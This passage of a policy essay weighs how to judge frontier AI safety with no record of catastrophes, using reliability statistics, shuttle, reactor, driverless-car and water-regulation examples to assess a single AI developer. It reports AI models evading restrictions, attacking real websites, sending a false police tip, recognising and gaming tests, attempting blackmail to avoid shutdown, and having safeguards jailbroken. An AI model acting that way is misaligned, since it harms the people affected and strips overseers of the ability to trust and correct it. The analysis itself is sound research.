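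Several developers might share a fault, for instance by using the same training method, which would reduce a sole developer's advantage of making fewer attempts. That advantage would also shrink if the sole developer built many systems in quick succession.

If the sole developer made a mistake, everyone who used frontier AI would be exposed to it at once, and with no alternative, it would be harder to stop using the system. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines had other aircraft to fly. According to Eleazer's *Launch failures*, planners meant NASA's space shuttle to be the only US launch vehicle, and crews drove bulldozers over stored Atlas rockets long before the first shuttle flew. After Challenger exploded in 1986, the shuttles did not fly again for 32 months.

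In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, dependence on one supplier is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it raises the chance that a sector cannot switch back after a disaster. Gans (2024) recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. For a sole developer's customers, that would mean keeping older systems, and people who know how to work without AI, until the new model had been in use long enough for its faults to show.

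## What can be inferred without a record of failures

The rarer a fault in a new model, the longer the model must be in use before the fault shows. A fault that appears once in a hundred uses will probably turn up on the first day, but one that appears once in a hundred million uses may stay hidden for months. Until it appears, the record looks the same as if the fault did not exist. Anyone estimating the risk of a catastrophe from frontier AI has no past catastrophes to count.

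### The rule of three

If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred uses without a failure put the limit at about 3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure.

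Each failure along the way makes the test longer:

| Failures seen in n trials | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The limit shows which failure rates are hard to reconcile with the record, not what the rate probably is. A short record excludes very few rates. In the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, general-purpose AI has caused no catastrophe. If each year counts as one trial, the exact formula excludes, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 53%. Four years without a catastrophe would happen 96% of the time if the annual risk were 1% and 66% of the time if it were 10%. Someone who initially thought those two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a 59% probability.

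Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the absence of disasters against the 2023 call for a pause, but that absence is weak evidence about catastrophes. It is better evidence about frequent, smaller harms, which would have shown up by now. Inferring even that much about catastrophes means assuming that the risk was the same each year, although the models became far more capable.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

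Aircraft engineers had to judge safety without a record of failures when computers took over flight controls. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

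In the same year, Butler and Finelli worked out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten.

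Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because common faults appear early and the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system that engineers tested and repaired. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the system for a long time again.

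Littlewood and Strigini calculated what to expect from a system when its clean record is the only evidence. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. An engineer needs other evidence to justify a much longer forecast. In one of their examples, someone can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably last a million hours only if they believed it almost as strongly before the test.

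In other kinds of engineering, that prior belief can come from a well-understood design with a margin for error. Engineers can design a bridge to hold several times its expected load, for example. Software usually has no single quantity like load to which they could add a margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that are not obvious.

Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can simulate them quickly, they can test years of use in days. AI developers can do something similar by running thousands of identical copies of a model, so 30,000 trials may take an afternoon. But Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noted that once computers had made very long tests practical, the main doubt became whether the tests could be trusted. Someone has to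 judge whether each answer was a failure, which is hard if the failure is a well-hidden lie. The test cases also have to resemble real use.

The number of users also makes the standard stricter. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If each of them used a system once a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 uses would produce 70,000 failures a week.

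### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much operation it can take to establish a safety record for a new technology. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, whose crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

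A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost covered the shorter distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. That difference is far too large to be luck. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

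The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record with no deaths would barely meet the 95% standard. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

Waymo could build its record because serious crashes among human drivers are common enough to provide a benchmark, and because it could have tried again after a bad crash. Most of the record comes from carrying paying passengers on public roads. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether new software is ready for release, then checks that judgement against the crash figures.

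### Twenty-four successful flights

NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. That record rules out only loss rates above about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

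The shuttle's first 24 flights could not settle the disagreement, because the chance of completing them without a loss was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The loss on the 25th flight settled it, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. That one accident was far stronger evidence than all the successes before it. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

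The engineers' estimate was better partly because it drew on other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no people.

Expert judgement was much less consistent when there was no record to rely on. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Frontier AI has no record comparable to that of the 2,900 rockets, so estimates of its risk depend mostly on expert judgement.

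NASA had also had warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

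### Counting meltdowns

Nuclear power has a much longer record than the shuttle, but its severe accidents are so rare that the record still leaves room for dispute. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis also known as WASH-1400, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so one meltdown would be the expected number. Whether the actual number contradicts the estimate depends on what counts as one event:

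| What is counted | Number | Chance of at least that many if one was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 26% |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 8% |
| Every reactor that melted in the three accidents | 5 | 0.4% |

People who leave out Chernobyl argue that its design would never have received a licence in the West. Counting all five reactors makes the estimate look badly wrong, but the 0.4% assumes that reactors fail independently, and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. Including early reactors that partially melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the count further. Operators improved their plants after each accident, so old accidents may overstate the present danger, though that argument would have been just as convincing in 2010, a year before Fukushima.

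The American record alone is no more conclusive. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the rule of three, the meltdown rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, more than ten times the rate the 1975 study predicted.

### What near misses add

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They realised in time what had happened and closed a backup valve. Eighteen months later much the same sequence led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

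In 1978 a review group recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse events like the one at Davis-Besse. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the programme the commission set up to do this after Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event or fault that could have been a step towards core damage. Plant operators must by law report events such as failures of safety equipment and unplanned shutdowns with complications. A national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the particular plant to estimate the probability that, given what had already gone wrong, the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged.

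In general, an event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and it includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the industry filed 165 reports in 2024 and analysts found ten precursors, including one that no plant had reported in this way.

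An event's calculated risk can be out of proportion to how dramatic the event was. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana took 41 minutes to put out and cut off outside power to some of the safety equipment, but its calculated risk was 6 in a million, below the threshold that applied at that plant, so it did not count. A backup generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee did count, although the NRC could not trace it to a mistake by the operator.

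Precursors make a short record more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry had 100 precursors in 5,000 reactor-years and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a meltdown. The expected number of meltdowns is then 0.1, or one per 50,000 reactor-years. Without data on precursors, showing a rate that low would take 150,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

The accuracy of the result depends on the probability assigned to each event. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a mistake in analysing those two would affect the result more than missing dozens of minor events. A plant model also includes no probability for a sequence that nobody has thought of, and the programme leaves out security incidents.

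Doing the same for AI would be harder. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was plainly a near miss for something worse. To estimate how likely it was to become a catastrophe, an analyst would have to list what else had to go wrong and know how often each of those things happens. Reactor engineers have failure rates for pumps, valves and generators, but nobody knows how often a model tries to evade monitoring or how often staff fail to notice.

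### What the AI record contains in 2026

Unlike the reactor programme, two public databases of AI incidents, the nonprofit AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely mainly on news reports. They therefore mostly contain incidents that journalists noticed, such as fake videos and chatbots that gave dangerous advice. They do not record how often people used the systems, so a rising count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more or that the press covers it more.

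Governments have begun to require developers to report incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that combine the reports and leave out names.

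The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dangerous event that someone stopped in time may not count. American reactor operators, by contrast, have to report safety equipment that failed even if nobody needed it at the time.

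Two disclosures in October 2026 show what such definitions could miss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The institute said no harm resulted.

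Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* in the same month. Its models had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case a model sent a false tip to a police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it.

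Neither disclosure describes an injury or serious damage, so California's law and the AI Act probably would not have required a report of these events. The public learned of them because the organisations chose to investigate and publish. That reflects well on those organisations, but we cannot estimate from it how many similar events others have missed or not disclosed.

### When the record starts again

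Even a complete list of incidents would lose some of its value with each new model. OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone. Suppose people have used an old model a million times and its successor 10,000 times, all without a serious failure. If the old record counts in full, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the new model's failure rate of about 1 in 340,000. If each old use counts for a tenth of a new one, the limit is 1 in 37,000, and if the old record counts for nothing, it is 1 in 3,300. The limit depends almost entirely on how similar the two models are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity even for ordinary software.

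The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a safety record inherited from earlier versions of a design can mislead. Earlier 737s had flown for decades, but the software that caused both MAX crashes was new to the 737, so their flights were no evidence that it was safe.

A developer could argue that its methods have a good record even if its latest model has none. Littlewood and Strigini provide a formula for this. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the next would have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. They think the formula's assumptions are probably optimistic, because it treats every product as equally difficult to get right. A more capable model is probably harder to make safe than the one before it, and could do more damage if it is unsafe.

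A record of passed tests is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests but recognises nine in ten of them and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 3,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on its failure rate in real use, and the testers would not know which of these cases they were in.

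The UK institute ran into this difficulty when it replayed its July incident with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate could have fallen because the models were safer, because they were better at spotting the test, or both. Airlines and reactor operators have not had to solve this problem for their machines, because a machine such as a jet engine does not run differently when it is being inspected, although their staff may well behave better during inspections.

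Records of real use avoid some of the difficulty, because a model that misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real will eventually do so while a customer is using it. Waymo built its evidence this way for failures that people can repair. Such records don't help with an accident that leaves no chance to learn from it.

### Who would report to whom

A single developer would have one statistical advantage. If everyone used one model, it would accumulate uses four times as fast as each of four models with a quarter of the users, so the upper limit on its failure rate, inferred from a record without failures, would fall four times as fast. The developer would also have no rivals to hide embarrassing incidents from, and could keep records of all of them in one place. But everyone would depend on the model while its record was still short.

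Incidents would be harder to learn about if there were only one developer. California's plan to publish summaries without names protects companies from embarrassment only while there are several of them. With one developer, everyone would know whose incidents they were, and anonymity could protect only individual employees. Victims and journalists would still find some cases, as Hugging Face did and as the Wall Street Journal did with OpenAI's shelved model, but accidents inside the developer's own computers may have no outside victim to report them.

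Government ownership could make it easier to keep incidents secret. In 1975 an accident near Leningrad damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's and revealed some of the flaws that the Soviet authorities failed to explain to Chernobyl's operators. A national AI project could give a more acceptable reason for classifying its incidents than avoiding embarrassment, such as keeping a weakness from foreign spies.

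Public bodies can also have financial reasons to play down risk. Feynman thought that NASA's managers might have claimed near-perfect reliability to keep the agency's government funding, although he allowed that they might sincerely have believed it. When the NRC moved its precursor programme to another office in 1998, the commissioners insisted that it stay independent of the staff who license reactors. A state that owned the only AI developer would need a similar separation, but it would be harder to achieve because the state would also regulate the developer and depend on its products.

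Feynman found one part of NASA that handled its own errors well. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any fault it found at that stage as serious. It had found only about six such faults in all of NASA's programming for the shuttle. Managers had nonetheless suggested cutting back the tests as an unnecessary expense.

The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and NASA at first seemed to follow the agency's rules when certifying the space shuttle's engines. When cracks appeared in the blades of a fuel pump, officials began counting only blades that had broken completely. By that definition no engine had failed. A sole AI developer that wrote its own definition of an incident could shorten its list in the same way, so someone else would have to write the definition.

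## Judging safety without a comparator

Even if an outsider defined what counts as an incident and the developer honestly reported every one, a regulator told of twelve incidents in a year would not know whether that was a good record. Careless managers might have caused them, or any developer might have had as many that year. Regulators of water monopolies have long used comparators to tell these explanations apart.

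At the end of February 2018 a cold spell nicknamed the "Beast from the East" hit Britain, and pipes burst in the thaw that followed. More than 200,000 customers in England and Wales lost their water for over four hours, and more than 60,000 for over twelve. The weather was a common shock, a condition that affects every firm alike. Any one company could have blamed it, but Ofwat, which regulates the private water companies of England and Wales, compared them and found that some had prepared well and others badly. It made four of them submit detailed improvement plans, which outside auditors had to check.

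### Paying each monopoly by the others' costs

Yardstick competition means regulating separate monopolies by judging each against the results of the others. It began as a way to control costs. If a regulator sets a monopoly's price to cover that monopoly's own costs, the firm has little reason to reduce them, because any saving soon lowers its price. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that each firm's price should depend on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. The economists Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, write the scheme for n firms as:

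p_i = Σ c_j / (n − 1) and T_i = Σ F_j / (n − 1), adding up over every firm j except i

Here c_j is firm j's cost of supplying one more unit, and F_j is what it has spent on lowering that cost. Firm i charges a price, p_i, equal to the average of the other firms' unit costs, and receives a lump sum, T_i, equal to the average of what those firms spent on lowering them. Neither formula includes firm i's own costs, so the firm keeps whatever it saves.

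Suppose three identical water companies each supply a million units a year at a cost of £10 a unit. One spends £1 million on better pumps, which cut its cost to £8. It still charges £10 because the other two companies' costs have not changed, so it makes £1 million after paying for the pumps. The other two may now charge only £9, and they lose money until they buy pumps too. Once they have, all three charge £8, the lump sum pays for the pumps, and customers get the whole benefit. If another £1 million would save only £500,000, no company spends it, which is also the best choice for society.

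Shleifer thought the scheme could be extended to firms that differ in ways a regulator can observe. He compared it to the way Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case. But the regulator has to know how the differences affect costs. Armstrong and Sappington point out that a mistake would leave some firms short of money and give others easy profits.

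The scheme can also discourage innovation. A firm whose research reduces every firm's costs also reduces the price it is allowed to charge. Similarly, if a regulator scored an AI developer's safety relative to its rivals, the developer could lower its own score by teaching them a better way to test models. US airlines avoided this problem by agreeing not to compete on safety.

### What a peer adds to the evidence

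The same comparison helps a regulator who wants only to know how well a firm is doing. A firm's measured performance in a given year can be written as:

performance = effort + common shock + luck

A firm's safety record depends on effort, which is everything its managers control, a common shock that affects all firms, and luck that affects only that firm. Suppose the common shock has a variance of 9 and luck has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely a quantity scatters around its average. A regulator who sees only one firm cannot separate effort from the shock and luck, so the noise in the regulator's judgement has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10.

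If the regulator subtracts a similar firm's performance, the common shock cancels, leaving the difference in effort plus both firms' luck. The variance of the noise falls to 2. If the regulator subtracts the average of m peers instead, the variance is 1 + 1/m. The last column of this table shows how far a firm whose effort is 3 points below its peers' would stand out, measured in standard deviations of the noise (the square root of its variance).

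| Peers | Noise | Shortfall of 3 points, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.9 |

Performance this bad would look like a slightly unlucky year if the firm had no peers, but it would be hard to explain by chance if the firm had one. Most of the benefit comes from that first peer. On these numbers, a merger that reduced four AI developers to two would raise the noise from 1.33 to 2, and merging the last two would raise it to 10.

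These figures depend on the common shock being large. If its variance were only 0.5, the noise for a lone firm would be 1.5, and subtracting a single peer would raise it to 2 by adding the peer's luck. Nobody has measured the two variances for AI. Common shocks are plausibly large, though, because a new way of tricking models or a wave of better-equipped hackers would affect every developer at about the same time.

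### A merger that cost the regulator a data point

In January 2024 Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought SES Water, a smaller company that supplies about 750,000 people in and around Surrey. The purchase did not reduce customers' choice, because no household could choose between the two companies. But the Water Industry Act 1991 also protects the regulator Ofwat's ability to compare companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must order an in-depth investigation of a merger between sizeable water companies unless it finds that the merger would not harm that ability, or that customers would gain enough to make up for the harm.

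Ofwat thought this merger would do harm. It uses statistical models to estimate what each company needs to spend, and the merger would reduce the number of companies in them from 17 to 16. Pennon's consultants, Oxera, calculated that losing any one company would increase the models' standard error by up to 5%, and Ofwat accepted the figure. Ofwat then checked the predictions for each remaining company in 24 models and found that between 50% and 60% would become less precise. Less precise models can lead Ofwat to allow any company too much money or too little, so the merger could harm customers throughout England and Wales, not just those in Surrey. SES controlled its costs poorly but performed well in many areas of service, and losing it could lower the targets Ofwat sets for every company.

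Oxera also argued that the merger would help by making the efficiency benchmark tougher. It had defined the benchmark as the company more efficient than three quarters of the others. Among 17 companies that is the fifth best, and among 16 it falls between the fourth and the fifth. Ofwat replied that the tougher benchmark came from the arithmetic and that no company had become more efficient.

The CMA's *Decision on duty to refer* (2024) found a realistic prospect of harm to Ofwat's comparisons, which Pennon had already conceded. It also explained why some of the models looked more precise without SES. Removing an unusual company makes the remaining ones look more alike, but when two similar companies have very different costs, that difference may be what a regulator ought to investigate. Similarly, if an unusually careful AI developer merged with a larger rival, the industry would look more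 uniform and lose the evidence that more care was possible.

Pennon offered to keep reporting the costs and performance of SES separately, as it already did for Bristol Water, which it had bought in 2021. Ofwat called the separate data "crucial", and the CMA's *Decision on acceptance of undertakings in lieu of reference* (2024) closed the case on those terms. The data are no longer independent, because one board now answers for all three sets. Ofwat can accept this because it has fourteen other comparators outside Pennon. If there were only one AI developer, the regulator would have no outside results to compare with its own, even if it ran rival laboratories.

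### Too much faith in comparison

A year later the Independent Water Commission, an official review led by Sir Jon Cunliffe, found that Ofwat had come to rely too much on comparison. Its *Final Report* (2025) concluded that Ofwat's statistical approach took too little account of each company's circumstances, and that Ofwat had not monitored the companies' finances or the condition of their pipes and treatment works closely enough. Critics told the Commission of a "doom loop" in which Ofwat set allowances from the records of efficient companies, so weak ones never had the money to catch up.

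Thames Water had the worst record on equipment condition by Ofwat's own measures. When it asked for more money for maintenance, Ofwat judged the evidence insufficient, rated the whole business plan inadequate and cut the company's allowed return by £141 million. Ofwat may have been right about the evidence, but a regulator that rewards low costs can penalise the company that most needs to spend. A cost yardstick would be worse for AI developers, because they could most easily look efficient by testing less. Armstrong and Sappington note that regulators who cap prices often add separate rewards and penalties for quality, as Ofwat does for leaks and interruptions to supply.

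The Commission still wanted benchmarking, to protect customers from the misuse of monopoly power. It recommended adding teams that know each company well, and giving their judgement and the models broadly equal weight. The government largely agreed. *A new vision for water* (2026), a white paper from the environment department, Defra, said that the current model "relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking" (quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May). Ministers plan to abolish Ofwat and set up a single water regulator with a team for each company.

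One risk of close supervision is that inspectors come to see things as the company does. *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), from the EFRA Committee of MPs that oversees the environment department, warned of "regulatory capture" and a "revolving door" between the new regulator and the companies. When there are other companies to compare, a supervisor's superiors can at least ask why a company with good reports does much worse than the others. The supervisors of a sole AI developer would not face that check.

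### Reviews by other reactor operators

Water regulators mainly compare figures, while nuclear operators also inspect one another. About every two years, INPO, the American utilities' own safety institute, sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how one another's plants scored at a private annual meeting. The industry's own insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

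Operators have good reason to accept these reviews because an accident at one plant hurts the owners of all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, utilities that had done nothing wrong faced new rules, delays and public hostility, in addition to their shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. Utilities could also share their weaknesses with little commercial risk at the time, since each had its own territory and could not lose customers to another. INPO survived the sale of many reactors to companies that do compete, which suggests that the shared danger matters more than the lack of rivalry.

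Peer pressure was not enough on its own, however. INPO had complained for years to Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then sent the company a damning report on its management, and the top executives left.

Reviewers can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither the regulator's inspectors nor the industry's reviewers had noticed the damage.

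The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators set up in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, runs similar reviews worldwide. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member. WANO's teams looked mainly at how staff ran a plant and much less at its design, so their reviews did not test whether a plant could withstand a large tsunami. After the Fukushima disaster, WANO made the reviews more frequent and widened them to cover emergency preparation and severe accidents.

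AI developers also depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a catastrophe at one could bring severe rules for all. Their nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Unlike INPO, it does not send teams to inspect and rate its members. AI developers also sell to the same customers, which the utilities of 1979 did not, so a company that admits a weakness may lose business to the company that hears about it. A merger would remove that obstacle but would also leave the developer without peers.

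### AI developers side by side

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with harmful requests, but that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, behaved at least as well as its own. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes.

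The results of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models show that the two companies made different choices between accuracy and usefulness. Without the comparison, one model's refusal to answer 70% of questions might have seemed necessary for accuracy, and another's many mistakes might have seemed necessary for usefulness. But the exercise covered only models that customers could already use, and each company relied on tests it had developed for its own. Such testing also depends on both companies continuing to allow it. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking its terms of use, though it said that access for safety testing would continue.

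Outsiders compare the companies' policies as well as their models. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or slightly less. None scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. According to the July edition, OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which makes it harder for the others to claim that publishing one is impractical. But the grades rely heavily on public documents, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming any safer.

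In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts took about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They eventually succeeded with every system they tested. The second result shows that developers can do much better than ten minutes, which a regulator who knew only the first result might not realise, but it does not show that seven hours is enough.

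If the same independent evaluators take up Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers of continuing access, they can compare things that are impossible to test from outside, such as how quickly each company notices when an agent escapes its limits. A merger would leave them only one set of practices to examine.

### Rivals as critics

Hadshar and Davidson argue that rivals would expose an AI's secret loyalties, and the same may be true of more ordinary faults. Few organisations other than developers have the expertise and computing power to test a frontier model, and developers do criticise one another. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety testing report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. They could point out that other leading developers usually published such reports. xAI published one the following month, although the criticism may not have been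 the reason. If there had been only one developer, its critics would have had no other company's practice to compare it with.

A rival's motive can also distort its criticism. In February 2025 Dario Amodei said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had performed worst in Anthropic's tests for information about biological weapons. He was then campaigning for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China. The result could still be right, but a regulator would want someone else to repeat the test. Anyone with enough computing power could have repeated it, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights.

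Rivals mostly see what a company sells. They did not find the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or the deception that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Faults inside a company usually come out through its own staff. Competition helps less directly here, because an engineer who resigns over safety at one developer can take a job at another. If there were only one developer, resigning would mean leaving frontier AI altogether, and fewer people would probably speak up.

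### Faults that everyone shares

Subtracting the peers' average removes any shortfall in effort that all the firms share, just as it removes the effects of shared weather. If every firm's effort fell by 3 points, the differences between them would not change.

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. A regulator who judged each model against the average of these five would have rated R1 better than normal, even though it attempted blackmail in 79% of trials.

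OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did so in only 9% and 1% of trials. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic adapted the scenario for the two models after they often misunderstood the original. Even so, they suggest that the best result anyone has achieved is a better yardstick, though it works only if at least one developer has avoided the fault.

Developers are likely to share faults because they train on much of the same text with similar methods, buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire one another's staff. Some also train models on the answers of a competitor's model, which can pass on its weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Four developers therefore provide less evidence than four independent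 comparators would, but more than a single comparator.

Firms that know how a regulator will judge them can also agree to make the test easy. If the three water companies in the earlier example had all agreed to leave their pumps as they were, each could have gone on charging £10, and nobody would have known that £8 was possible. Shleifer's scheme assumes that firms do not collude. AI companies that meet to agree on safety standards could agree on weak ones, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that the standards were weak.

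Comparison with rivals can lower a developer's safety standards even if the companies never agree to lower them. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. A sole developer would not have this reason to relax its requirements, which is an advantage of having only one. But if it lowered its standards for some other reason, outsiders would have no rival's standards to compare them with.

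### Borrowing a comparator from abroad

Scotland has a single publicly owned water company, Scottish Water. With no domestic peers to compare it with, its regulator uses the costs of English and Welsh water companies to judge whether it is as efficient as it should be. This works because the companies do similar work and their regulator, Ofwat, publishes detailed figures about them.

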